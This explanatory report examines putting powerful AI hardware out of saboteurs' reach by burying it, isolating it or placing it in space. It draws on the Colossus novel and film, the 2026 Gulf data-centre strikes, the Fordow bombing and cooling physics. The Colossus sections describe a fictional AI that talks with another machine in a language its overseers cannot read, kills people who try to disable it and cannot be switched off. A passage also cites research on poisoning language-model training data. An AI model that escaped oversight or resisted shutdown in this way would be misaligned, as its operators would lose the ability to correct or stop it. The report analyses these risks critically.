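# Putting a powerful AI out of saboteurs' reach: physical isolation and its limits

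## What does it mean to put an AI out of reach?

A powerful AI system runs on physical machines, and people can bomb those machines, cut their power, tamper with them or switch them off. Out-of-reach placement means putting an AI's hardware where people cannot physically reach it, or can do so only with great difficulty. Possible sites include the inside of a mountain, a hall with no network connection, the seabed, the Moon, and Earth orbit, where an orbital data centre (a satellite, or a linked group of satellites, carrying AI chips) would run on solar power. The aim is to protect the system from saboteurs, meaning anyone who tries to damage, corrupt or stop it without authority, whether a state, a group, a lone attacker or an insider. The operator is the company or government that owns the system and has the authority to run, change and stop it.

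No operator has yet isolated a powerful AI in this way. The evidence on how well it might work comes from buried nuclear plants, sealed data centres, satellites and records of failed hardware, along with strategic arguments about how rival states would react. The best description of the complete arrangement, including the political speech that justifies it, is still in a novel, D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966). In the novel and its 1970 film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a government hands control of its nuclear weapons to a computer that nobody can get at.

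### The machine in the mountain

In the film, Colossus sits deep inside the Rocky Mountains, with its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat around it. Weidenbaum (2020), in *KLAATU YOU (41)*, describes the opening sequence, in which the chief designer, Charles Forbin, surveys the banks of computers alone and then leaves over a retractable bridge. Retracting the bridge lets the builders close off that way in after they leave.

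Forbin then presents the machine to the public. The blog Sci-Fi Film Fiesta (2020) quotes him calling it "self-sufficient, self-protected, self-generated". In the strict sense, a self-sufficient system can power, repair and replace itself with nothing supplied by people. This is a far stronger property than hardening, which only means making a site harder to damage, for example with rock, concrete, guards or air defence. Colossus is hardened and, unlike an ordinary bunker, is also defended by the missiles it controls.

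In the film, the President justifies building such a machine by saying that people make mistakes, and that nuclear weapons have made those mistakes too dangerous. He says a machine will make better decisions because it feels no fear, hate or envy and cannot launch in a fit of temper. But the machine will stay impartial only if nobody can get in and change it, and it will deter an enemy only if the enemy cannot disable it first. The designers therefore shut everybody out. The government in the novel reasons the same way, and expects irreversible control by an unemotional and impregnable computer to make the world safer.

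The argument goes wrong at its last step, when it moves from keeping enemies away from the machine to keeping everyone away. Kirkus Reviews (1967) quoted the novel's phrase, "no human being can touch Colossus", and added that nobody could turn it off either. More than fifty years later, *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, a design critique of the film from Sci-fi Interfaces, raised the same problem. The critic finds most of the plot believable, given a machine of that intelligence. The major exception is that competent engineers would leave themselves no way to unplug it. The critic concedes that the alternative is hard to specify, since somebody must decide who gets to pull the plug and under what circumstances.

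### What still crossed the boundary

Nobody in the story regains control of Colossus by breaking into the mountain. Forbin rules out sabotaging the machine because his team spent eleven thousand man-years making it impenetrable. A good deal still passes between Colossus and the outside world, and the people who want control back have to work through that.

One gap in Colossus's isolation is a communications link. Shortly after activation, Colossus reports that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, and asks for a channel to it. The President agrees because his side wants to know what Guardian can do, and the staff expect to keep classified material off the line. The two machines start with multiplication tables, move on to mathematics that the scientists cannot follow, and settle on a language that only they can read. The staff can no longer supervise the link, so the two governments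 agree to cut it. Colossus looks for another route, demands the connection back, and fires a missile at the Soviet Union while Guardian fires one at Texas. In the film, the engineers restore the link in time for Colossus to shoot down the missile aimed at Texas, but the American missile destroys a Soviet oil complex and a nearby town. In the novel, the computers intercept the missiles once the link is restored, but the explosions still kill thousands. Cutting a link can control a machine only if the machine has no other way to act against the people who cut it.

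The film's plotters also try to attack Colossus through its routine test programs, which technicians still have a legitimate way to enter during maintenance. They submit an overload disguised as an ordinary test. Forbin has already concluded that Colossus has grown too powerful to overload, and he is right. The machine recognises the attempt as deliberate and has the people responsible shot (two technicians, according to the synopsis in TCM's *The Forbin Project*).

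The most promising target is the weapons, which lie outside the mountain and need people to service them. American and Soviet officials draw up a three-year plan to replace the triggers with dummies as each missile comes due for maintenance. Then the merged machines order both governments to point their missiles at countries the machines don't yet control. Colossus could launch the missiles from the start, as Sci-fi Interfaces points out, but it could not aim them, so crews have to realign every one by hand. The plotters see a chance to replace the triggers much faster than planned. Colossus lets them carry on, then detonates two missiles, one in each country, killing thousands.

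The novel handles the missile plot with more care. Its conspirators rely on couriers because the computers have access to every telephone line, including the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Colossus discovers the plot anyway, sets off a warhead that the crews have tampered with, and has a Soviet missile fired at Los Angeles. According to Dellinger's *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (2019), every attempt at sabotage in the first book fails. Colossus is defeated only in the 1974 sequel, when Forbin, whom its worshippers regard as its apostle, helps strip it of its memory on instructions radioed from Mars. Even then, the attack comes from someone close to the system and doesn't require storming the mountain.

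Colossus depends on human labour, despite Forbin's boast that it is self-sufficient. It needs crews to maintain and aim its missiles, technicians to install its cameras and build its voice, and workers to build its larger successor, on Crete in the film and on the Isle of Wight in the novel. It gets this labour through threats, which work because it can see nearly everything (the film gives it more than a hundred thousand remote sensors) and can kill from a distance. If it had lacked either ability, the maintenance crews would have had real power over it.

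None of this is evidence that real events would go that way. Jones decided that the machine would want the link, see through the plots and have missiles available; another novelist could have let the dummy triggers work. Sci-fi Interfaces complains, fairly, that the film mostly has its characters talk about the machine's intelligence and seldom shows it. But fiction can show what an idea involves by filling in the details, which here include the things a sealed machine still exchanges with the world and the fact that its builders are locked out along with the enemy.

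### A vessel in space

A gentler modern form of the idea appeared in 2026, when a contributor to an online forum proposed that a superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses human intelligence, should live in space on a self-sustaining vessel and act as a peaceful observer and guide. The contributor argued that on Earth, political or military powers could turn it into a weapon or force it to choose between obedience and morality, and that its presence might interfere with natural human development. In space, the contributor argued, it would be safe from "human threats", could think beyond short-term politics, and could communicate with people as a teacher does with pupils.

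The proposal's reasoning is close to that of the President's speech in *Colossus*. People are corruptible, so the wise machine needs protection from them. Unlike Colossus, the proposed AI would not control missiles, and it would be committed to non-violence and respect for free will. The proposal invites readers to say whether this vision is "dangerously idealistic".

The post says "self-sustaining" without describing the power supply, the spare parts or the factory that would make new chips. Distance also does less than the contributor hopes. Whether the AI teaches or dominates depends on its values and on what it can send down to Earth, and if it can talk to governments, it can try to manipulate them from orbit just as it could from Virginia. Distance does reliably change who can intervene. It would keep a corrupt general away from the machine, along with an honest engineer who had found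 a mistake in the values it was launched with, so the vessel is safe only if its makers got everything important right before departure.

### What there is to protect

Colossus was a single machine in one place. Present-day AI is harder to lock up because it has several parts, which differ in how they break, how people steal them, and how quickly their loss would be felt.

The part of an AI system closest to being "the AI" is a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model elsewhere. Even a very large model's file would fit on a few storage drives. Destroying a building therefore doesn't destroy the AI if a copy survives in another one, and an attacker can take the AI by copying the file without damaging the building. An operator worried only about losing the weights could keep duplicates in a few well-guarded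 vaults, which would cost very little compared with a data centre in a mountain or on the Moon.

The machinery that runs the weights is the part that needs a mountain. A large site holds many thousands of specialised processors working together. These chips are expensive, they come from a small number of factories, and some fail every month. They also need a great deal of electricity. The biggest sites use hundreds of megawatts, about the output of a whole power-station unit. Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, so cooling is as essential as power, and it requires pumps, pipes and somewhere outside for the heat to go. A saboteur who cannot get near a single chip may still be able to stop all of them by disabling the cooling, which would force them to shut down within minutes.

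Inside the site, a network of cables and switches joins the chips into one system. Other connections carry questions in and answers out. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and the outside world. It removes a remote attacker's easiest path, but it also prevents people and machines outside from using the AI over a network, and most operators run an AI mainly so that others can use it.

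Finally, the site needs staff to keep it running, including technicians who replace dead parts, engineers who update the software, and guards who watch the doors. Each of them is also a potential insider threat, because they already have access to the site and a good reason to be there.

The difficulty of isolating an AI also depends on whether it is being trained or run. Training, the process that produces a model's weights, uses an enormous number of chips for weeks or months, along with vast amounts of data. Running a finished model takes far less at a time, and an operator can spread the work over many sites. A remote bunker that could run a finished model might be unable to train the next one.

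### Three aims for one wall

People who want to put an AI out of reach may have any of three goals, and arguments for one goal are often mistaken for arguments for another.

Putting an AI out of reach means protecting it from saboteurs so that it stays fully under its operator's control. A bank vault works the same way, stopping thieves but opening for the manager.

Containment limits what the AI can do to the outside world, and a machine can have almost perfect protection with hardly any containment. A prison is the better comparison here, because the danger is inside. A critic at Sci-fi Interfaces argues that Forbin's team should have contained their machine from the beginning against the steps it later takes: improving its own reasoning and hardware, controlling people through murder, and seizing weapons. Instead, they let it listen in on every continent and gave it a nuclear arsenal.

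Commitment keeps operators from changing their minds. Some vaults have a time lock that even the manager can't open until morning, so robbers gain nothing by threatening him. A government might want the same for an AI, to convince an enemy that retaliation is certain, or to stop a later and worse government from misusing the system. The President in *Colossus* proudly announces this aim, and the forum contributor who worries about corrupt systems has it in mind too. It is also the most dangerous of the three aims, because it leaves operators no way to correct errors in the other two.

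The same wall can serve protection, containment and commitment to some degree, which is why people confuse them, but each aim requires different access to the AI. An operator who wants protection still needs to let the right people in and make use of the AI. Containment requires inspecting and restricting whatever the AI sends out. Commitment requires that there be no way in, or none that anyone now alive can use. So showing that two hundred metres of granite will stop a bomb doesn't show that the AI inside can't send harmful instructions over a cable, and locking a site's own engineers out doesn't by itself make it safer from hackers.

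Any proposal to put an AI out of reach therefore has to answer three questions. The first is whether the separation holds, against which saboteur and method, and for how long. Rock that stops a missile, for example, won't stop someone with a stolen password. The second is what must still pass through the separation. Electricity or fuel, spare parts, data, instructions and answers all have to enter or leave, and each is a possible route in for a saboteur or out for the AI. The third is who can stop the system. A kill switch, which lets an authorised person stop an AI at once, weakens the separation because a saboteur may be able to reach it if the operator can. If nobody can reach it, the operator has built an AI that nobody can stop, like the fictional computer Colossus.

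## Who would sabotage an AI system, and by what routes?

Whether physical isolation stops saboteurs depends on who they are and what they want. Some want to destroy an AI system, while others want to delay it, hold it for ransom, or leave it running with a flaw that serves them.

### The attackers

Rival states have the widest choice of means, and might use them to slow a competitor's AI programme. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) maps what a country needs to build AI, including chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and treats each as something an adversary could try to degrade. The methods it discusses include drone strikes, cyberattacks, supply-chain interference, economic pressure, and information campaigns that stir up local anger at data centres. Its model is a causal diagram without numbers, so it cannot rank these methods by effect. According to the theory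 of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the threat of such sabotage would deter rival states from bidding for AI dominance.

States also attack data centres for reasons that have little to do with AI. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, argue that Iran's strikes on data centres in 2026 punished important American companies and their regional customers, and carried a threat of more to come. They also suggest that China could try to capture new AI data centres in southern Taiwan intact during an invasion.

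Armed groups have fewer resources, but cheap drones have put large buildings within their range. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) describes companies building AI infrastructure in Saudi Arabia in October 2026 while the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement, were still attacking the country. Vogt and Kollars expect terrorist groups to treat data centres as symbols of the West. An attack on a symbol can succeed without lasting damage, so such a group may choose a famous or poorly defended site over the most important one.

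Most opponents of AI or of data centres use planning objections, lawsuits and votes. A few people attempt sabotage, and their grievance need not concern AI. In 2021, Seth Pendley, a Texan angry at the US government, pleaded guilty to plotting to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. He hoped to knock out much of the internet, but he sought the explosives from an undercover FBI agent.

Criminals want money, so they usually have a reason to keep the system intact. A ransom demand works only if the owner can get something back. Criminals may also steal model weights and sell them, possibly to a state.

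Walls and air defences offer no protection against insiders, who may act out of resentment, conviction or greed, or because somebody has threatened them. In October 2024, the Chinese technology company ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The company said its commercial products were unaffected and that online accounts of enormous losses were exaggerated.

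### Six routes

The Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy think tank, points out that the cloud relies on buildings, power lines, cooling systems, cables and staff that are vulnerable in war. AI adds two less visible routes for sabotage: the suppliers who make its hardware and software, and the data and weights that determine how the model behaves.

| Route | Attackers best placed to use it | What distance could close | What distance leaves open |
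|---|---|---|---|
| Force against the building | Rival states, armed groups, lone attackers | Intruders, vehicles and short-range weapons | Any weapon that can still reach the site |
| Power and cooling | Rival states, armed groups, violent opponents | Attacks on the public grid, if the site makes its own power | Damage to its generators, fuel supply or heat outlets |
| The network | Rival states, criminals | Little, unless the operator also cuts the connection | Remote attack through any remaining link |
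| Hardware and software suppliers | Rival states, insiders at a supplier | Almost nothing | Faults present at delivery, harmful updates, withheld parts |
| People with access | Insiders, and anyone who bribes or threatens them | Tampering on site, if nobody works there | The people who build, load or remotely control the system |
| Training data or model weights | Rival states, insiders, criminals | Theft or alteration of storage drives on site | Corruption before installation or through later updates |

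Distance protects an AI system best against physical attack. It can also protect the power supply, but only if the operator replaces the public grid with a source that is equally hard to reach. If the site is unstaffed, no disgruntled technician is there to sabotage the system, although the engineers who send it commands can still do harm remotely.

Saboteurs can also attack over a network, from distances a bomber cannot cross. An air gap removes the direct connection, but people may still carry malware across it, as happened when the Stuxnet worm reached a buried Iranian nuclear plant.

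Isolation may make the risk from suppliers worse. An engineer can pull a suspect chip from an ordinary data centre and examine it. If the chip is on the Moon, the operator has to trust it, work around it or abandon it. A remote location also doesn't reduce dependence on whoever makes the replacements. The Gulf states depend almost entirely on one American company, Nvidia, for advanced AI chips, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). The two main AI computing companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), G42 and Core42, can buy advanced chips without a US export licence only until 6 April 2027, unless Washington decides otherwise. Export restrictions aren't sabotage, but they give a foreign government leverage over the site, which physical isolation would not remove.

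Saboteurs can corrupt training data long before anyone chooses a site for the system. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that the number of harmful documents needed to plant a fault barely rose as language models grew. A developer therefore can't count on a huge data set to dilute them. The researchers tested simple faults in models much smaller than today's largest, so the result doesn't establish that a saboteur could plant a subtle one in a leading system. But if someone did, the operator would bring the fault into the isolated site along with the model, and the site's physical defences wouldn't remove it.

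### The Gulf strikes of 2026

The fullest public record of an attack on large data centres comes from the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel struck Iran. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, had data centres in the UAE and Bahrain that ran general services for banks, governments and other customers. They were not built around a single powerful AI.

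The first reported impact came on 1 March, at about 4.30 pm UAE time. Amazon's initial notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, described objects striking a data centre and starting a fire. Firefighters then shut off the power, including the backup generators meant to keep the site running through a power cut.

Amazon soon confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its UAE facilities and that another had damaged a facility in Bahrain by landing nearby. In *Iran's revenge*, Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Amazon's sites had guards, fences, cameras and alarms meant to keep out intruders.

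Amazon also relied on having several sites. It divides its cloud into regions, each with at least three groups of data centres called "availability zones". The zones in a region are far enough apart that one accident should not disable them all, but within 100 kilometres of one another so that data can pass between them quickly. If one data centre fails, others take over its work. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that losing one would matter little to Amazon, but that losing several could leave it with too little capacity.

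That is close to what happened in the UAE. A copy of Amazon's log in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) records that two of the three zones were badly impaired by 3 March. The third was still running, but some of its services had problems because they depended on the other two. Customers had trouble with rented servers, file storage, databases and the control panel they used to manage them. DeepLearning.AI's *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the effects reached banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery. It also reports that the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's AI model Claude, though the military did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations.

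Engineers could repair some of this with software. By the afternoon of 3 March, customers in the UAE could again save new files and retrieve them, according to a copy of Amazon's notice kept by IsDown (2026), a service that tracks outages. Full access to files saved before the strikes had to wait for repairs to the damaged infrastructure.

Amazon at first expected recovery in Bahrain to take at least a day. Reuters reported a second disruption there later in March, and in April the loss of a second zone took the whole region offline. By 30 April, Amazon expected recovery to take several months, according to *Impaired Cluster Operations*, which the database company MongoDB wrote for its customers. On 21 July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Altawell (2026), in *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon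 data infrastructure in Bahrain*, reported that nobody could independently verify the claim. The region had already been offline for months, so an outage can't confirm the strike, though later accounts sometimes repeat it as fact.

Amazon announced on 15 September that some of the data was permanently lost. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that the loss covered anything stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what its backup design could withstand. In late October, almost eight months after the first strike, Amazon had not restored service in Bahrain or parts of the UAE, and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

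Most customers had left by then. On 3 March, Amazon had advised them to restore their systems from copies in other regions and redirect their traffic there, suggesting the United States, Europe or Asia-Pacific. Amazon later said that many were successfully running their applications from other parts of the world. But customers whose only copy was in the damaged region were in serious trouble. MongoDB warned that its customers' systems in Bahrain could no longer be moved, backed up or restored.

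Sites other than Amazon's were also at risk. A strike damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai about a month after the first attacks, according to the Modern War Institute, and Iran named eighteen companies as legitimate military targets. Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data centre planned with OpenAI, but Clancy and Naugle report that it did not carry out the threat. The UAE has since considered underground sites. So far, events in the Gulf are strong evidence about how ordinary data centres fail under attack, but much weaker evidence about how far a state would go to stop a particular AI.

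### Attacks on the power supply

Saboteurs without drones can attack something easier to reach than a data hall, such as the electricity supply, as in two arson attacks in Berlin. In one of them, in September 2025, a fire at two pylons cut power to about 50,000 customers in the south-east of the city, including businesses in the Adlershof technology park. An anonymous letter published online claimed responsibility and named the park's technology companies, including some working on AI and armaments, as the intended target.

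On 3 January 2026, a fire on a cable bridge in the south-west cut power to about 45,000 households and more than 2,000 businesses, some of them for over four days. A letter in the name of the Vulkangruppe ("Volcano Group"), a label that far-left arsonists have used in Germany since 2011, described the fire as an attack on the fossil-fuel industry and included a complaint about AI's demand for energy. Neither letter proves the motive, since anyone can claim responsibility for a fire. If both are genuine, hostility to AI was one motive among others both times, though most of the people who lost power had no connection with AI.

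A large data centre would normally get through the first hours of such an outage on batteries and diesel generators, but in a longer one it would depend on fuel deliveries. Some of the biggest planned AI sites would generate their own electricity instead of using the public grid, but this can create a new weak point. Vogt and Kollars describe a proposed campus in Utah with a nine-gigawatt power station and a dedicated natural gas pipeline. Damage to that pipeline might shut down the campus, even though a fire on the public grid's pylons would not.

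### Large targets and spare copies

The Utah proposal also shows how much AI computing developers want to put in one place. Vogt and Kollars list planned sites of 11 gigawatts in Texas and 7.2 gigawatts in Montana, and warn that such campuses concentrate great economic and military value in a handful of fixed locations. Developers put the chips close together because many thousands of them work on the same model during training and must keep exchanging results, which takes longer over long distances.

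Concentrating AI chips at one site raises the reward for a single successful attack. A drone costs the same whether it hits a small hall or one that holds a tenth of a country's AI chips, and a site that large is hard to hide. Concentration also helps the defender, because one set of air defences can cover everything, but the operator may lose it all at once if those defences fail.

Dividing chips among several sites can make a total loss much less likely. If each site has a one in ten chance of being destroyed during a war, an operator with all its chips at one site has a one in ten chance of losing them all. If it divides them equally among three sites whose risks are independent, that chance falls to one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), although the average loss is still a tenth of the chips.

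The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that sites fail independently. A burst pipe in one building doesn't make a failure in the next much more likely, but an enemy can attack three buildings in one night. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, attributes the Gulf failures to attacks that damaged several sites simultaneously, causing standard backup arrangements to fail. Sites within 100 kilometres of each other gave good protection against a local accident but much less against a regional war.

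EnterpriseAM reported in October 2026 that the UAE was considering spreading its planned five-gigawatt AI campus across a network of data centres around the country. An attacker would then have to find and hit more targets, though all of them would still be within Iran's range. The dispersed layout would suit running finished models better than training new ones.

Destroying a site also does less lasting damage if a copy of the model's weights survives elsewhere, because the operator doesn't have to repeat months of training. Developers also save an unfinished model's state at intervals during training, and if those saves are stored elsewhere, a strike erases only the progress made since the last save. An attacker who wants to permanently eliminate the model must therefore find every copy, while one who only wants to cause a delay can concentrate on chips and electricity.

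A spare copy of the weights doesn't replace the lost chips, though. Amazon's customers could move because the company had 39 regions around the world and capacity to offer them. A government whose only large AI site was destroyed might still have the weights but nowhere to run them.

Some Gulf customers are already looking for other places to host their systems. Cormac Watters, an Oracle executive quoted in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), described a "digital embassy", which would let a country move a threatened national cloud abroad and keep sovereignty over it. He called the arrangement complex and said regulators would have to approve it for some customers, such as banks. Oracle also does not publicize the locations of its newer Gulf sites. This precaution is cheaper, but it becomes less useful as the buildings get larger.

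Each additional copy of a model's weights gives thieves another place to steal them from and increases the number of people the operator must trust. Copying also doesn't help if a saboteur altered the weights beforehand, because every copy will have the same damage. To recover, the operator needs a version from before the change and a way to identify it.

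## Does burying it protect it?

An operator that wants all its chips in one place can try to protect them by burying them. No enemy is known to have attacked a buried AI data centre, so the best test so far of what depth can do against a determined state is Iran's plant at Fordow. Iran put the plant inside a mountain so that it could survive bombing, and the United States bombed it in June 2025.

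### A plant meant to survive an air raid

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant about 20 kilometres north of the city of Qom. It held gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that raise the proportion of uranium-235. Most reactor fuel needs this isotope, and weapons need it at higher concentrations. Iran disclosed the plant to the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in September 2009. The IAEA report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) quotes Iran's explanation that its main enrichment plant, at Natanz, faced threats of military attack and that a contingency plant would keep enrichment going if Natanz were attacked.

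Inspectors who visited that October found space for about 3,000 centrifuges, along with a utilities building that housed transformers and water chillers. Iran told them it would assemble Fordow's centrifuges at Natanz, so even under Iran's plan, the plant in the mountain depended on another site.

Secrecy gave it little protection. The IAEA had commercial satellite images of construction there from as early as 2002. In his *Second Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer* (2025), General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that an officer at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which specialises in deeply buried targets, started studying the site in 2009. The officer and a colleague spent more than 15 years on its geology, its ventilation and exhaust shafts, its electrical system, and every piece of equipment that went in or out. During that time they realised that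 the United States had no weapon able to destroy the site, and they worked with industry to develop one.

The result was the GBU-57, a 13.6-tonne bomb that only the B-2 stealth bomber drops. *Obliterated or simply obscured?*, an article on the strikes, reports that the bomb can burrow through 60 metres of ordinary concrete, or less if the concrete is reinforced, and that repeated hits on the same spot go deeper. Fordow's tunnels are probably 80 to 90 metres down, according to the BBC's *Damaged or destroyed*. Rock and concrete resist a bomb differently, so these figures don't settle whether the bomb could have reached the halls, and Western officials disagreed about that before the raid.

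### What the bombs did

On 22 June 2025, American bombers dropped twelve GBU-57s on Fordow. Ventilation shafts offered an easier way in than solid rock, and Caine said that planners chose two and assigned six bombs to each. Iran had covered the shafts with concrete a few days earlier, so the first bomb at each shaft was meant to remove the cap. The next four were to go down the shaft at over 300 metres a second and explode inside, with a sixth in reserve. According to the military's modelling, blast and pressure travelling through the open tunnels caused most of the damage.

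Satellite images support the choice of target but complicate the details. In *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted six craters and concluded that two bombs had struck each one, apparently aimed at ventilation shafts.

The United States dropped only two of the same bombs on Natanz, where the enrichment halls are much closer to the surface. In *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso of the Institute for Science and International Security judged that both probably went straight into a hall. Depth made Fordow much harder to attack, requiring six times as many bombs, which had taken years to develop. No armed group could have carried out the raid, and very few states could have tried. But the United States did, and its bombs got in through openings that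 the plant needed to operate.

The extent of the damage is less certain. Lopez (2025) wrote in the Pentagon's own news report, *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site*, that the bombs destroyed the facility and set Iran's nuclear efforts back by years. But analysts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency suggested in a leaked early assessment, marked "low confidence", that the core of Iran's nuclear programme had survived and that the delay would be months. An American official told the New York Times, according to Ynet, that the strike had not obliterated Fordow but had taken it "off the table".

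Michigan Public's *Obliterated?* (2025) reported that Israel's Atomic Energy Commission called the plant "inoperable" and that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, believed its centrifuges no longer worked. In the same report, David Albright expected serious damage but thought it might be hard to confirm unless somebody went in. His institute later estimated that the June strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). But in November 2026 an Iranian member of parliament claimed that the American attack had destroyed neither the centrifuges nor the highly enriched uranium, according to Sputnik's *伊朗議員：美國襲擊未損毀離心機及濃縮鈾* (2026).

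Some of these statements are compatible. Fordow could be permanently inoperable even if the whole nuclear programme, including any uranium or equipment that Iran had moved or kept elsewhere, was delayed by only months or years. But the claims that the centrifuges were wrecked and that they were undamaged conflict, and no independent inspector has been able to check. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) confirmed in mid-November 2026 that Iran had still not let the agency back into any of the bombed sites.

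Using satellite images, Albright and colleagues reported in November 2025 that Iranian crews had built roads to the bomb holes, briefly put up a crane, and then filled the holes with soil. Soil also blocked the tunnel entrances, and the ventilation system would need rebuilding or repair before the plant could run again. The Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported that the IAEA noticed some activity at Fordow early in 2026 but could not tell what it was for. Ynet's *Satellite images show Iran rebuilding suspected nuclear weapons site* reported that earth still covered the entrances in June and that Iran had added barriers along the roads leading to them.

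Fordow therefore seems to have stood idle for well over a year. The bombs may have wrecked the halls, or Iran may see no point in repairing a plant that the United States could bomb again. Either way, Iran built Fordow so that enrichment could continue through an attack, and the visible evidence suggests that the attack stopped enrichment there.

Chips might survive an explosion that would ruin a centrifuge hall. Centrifuges are delicate and spin very fast, whereas engineers can mount computers on springs to absorb shock. But the chips would still need power and cooling afterwards.

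### Computers already underground

Several companies run data centres in old shelters and mines. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes Pionen, which lies about 30 metres below Stockholm. Sweden built it in 1943 as a civil defence bunker, and the internet company Bahnhof now runs servers there. Its backup diesel engines come from German submarines and can supply about 1.5 megawatts. Pionen normally runs on the city's electricity, and its data cables and cooling also connect it to the surface.

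Iron Mountain's site at Boyers, Pennsylvania, a former limestone mine, is much larger. The mine was not designed to withstand bombs, but its rock gives good protection from storms and intruders. It stays at 12 to 13 °C and has a single entrance road. Semafor reported in February 2025 that the company rents out 330,000 square feet (about 31,000 square metres) of data centre space there. At roughly one kilowatt per square metre, a reasonable figure for ordinary servers, that space would use around 30 megawatts if fully equipped. Like Pionen, the site depends on outside electricity and data lines.

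The US military opened the Cheyenne Mountain Complex inside a granite mountain in Colorado in 1967, to keep command and communications working after a nuclear first strike. Its six diesel generators can produce about 10.5 megawatts between them, but the local grid normally supplies the power. Air, fuel and communications must also reach it from outside.

Underground bunkers withstand a near miss better than a direct hit. Survival Condo, a Kansas company, sells bunkers modelled on Cold War missile silos, built 60 metres underground with concrete walls nearly three metres thick. Jonas Mureika, a physicist at Loyola Marymount University, told Semafor that a missile landing within about 300 metres would still damage them. The company's owner says the bunkers could run independently for at least a few years, but none of the builders who spoke to Semafor cited a completed project.

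All these places are small beside the largest AI sites. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing, put xAI's Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026). That is about 90 times what Cheyenne Mountain's generators can produce, and more than 600 times what Pionen's can. (The site shares a name with the machine in Jones's novel but isn't an attempt to build it.) The Modern War Institute notes that a single rack of AI chips can need over 100 kilowatts, against 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors. Cheyenne Mountain's generators could run about a hundred AI racks at 100 kilowatts each, with no power left for cooling.

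### Getting the heat out

The heat from the chips has to leave the mountain as fast as they produce it. A kilogram of water absorbs about 4.2 kilojoules for each degree it warms, so warming it by 10 °C takes 42 kilojoules. A 100-megawatt site produces 100,000 kilojoules of heat every second, so removing that heat with water that warms by 10 °C takes about 2,400 kilograms of water a second, or 2.4 cubic metres. A one-gigawatt site needs ten times that.

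A nuclear reactor inside the mountain would remove the need for an outside power line, but it would make the heat problem worse. Reactors typically produce about two units of waste heat for each unit of electricity. To run a gigawatt of chips, the operator would have to get rid of about three gigawatts of heat, one from the chips and two from the reactor.

The table assumes that the water warms by 10 °C and flows through the pipe at three metres a second.

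| Site | Heat to remove | Water per second | Width of a single pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pionen, backup engines at full output | 1.5 MW | 0.04 m³ | 12 cm |
| Cheyenne Mountain, generators at full output | 10.5 MW | 0.25 m³ | 33 cm |
| Boyers, rough estimate if full | 30 MW | 0.7 m³ | 55 cm |
| Colossus 2, if it were underground | 946 MW | 23 m³ | 3.1 m |
| One-gigawatt site with its own reactor | 3,000 MW | 72 m³ | 5.5 m |

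The flow in the last row is roughly that of the River Thames as it enters London. The site would also need a second pipe of the same size, because water has to come in as well as go out.

Engineers can reduce these numbers. Letting the water warm by 20 °C halves the flow. Evaporating it in cooling towers saves far more, because turning water into vapour absorbs a lot of heat. Removing a gigawatt of heat would then take only about 0.4 cubic metres a second, or 36,000 cubic metres a day. That is still about twice the five million gallons a day that the Modern War Institute gives for some of the larger data centres. The towers also have to stand in the open, where they are easy to see and hit.

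Cooling with air would require far larger openings than cooling with water. Removing a gigawatt of heat with air that warms by 10 °C takes about 83,000 cubic metres of air a second. Even at 10 metres a second, that much air would need an opening larger than a football pitch. A site the size of Pionen would need only about 12 square metres.

A cool mountain can't simply absorb the heat either. In one day, a gigawatt of heat would warm about four million cubic metres of granite by 10 °C. That is a cube 160 metres on each side, and the site would need another the next day. Rock also conducts heat slowly, so the tunnels would get hot long before the rest of the mountain did. The steady coolness of a mine like Boyers is a real saving for a modest data centre but makes little difference to one the size of Colossus 2.

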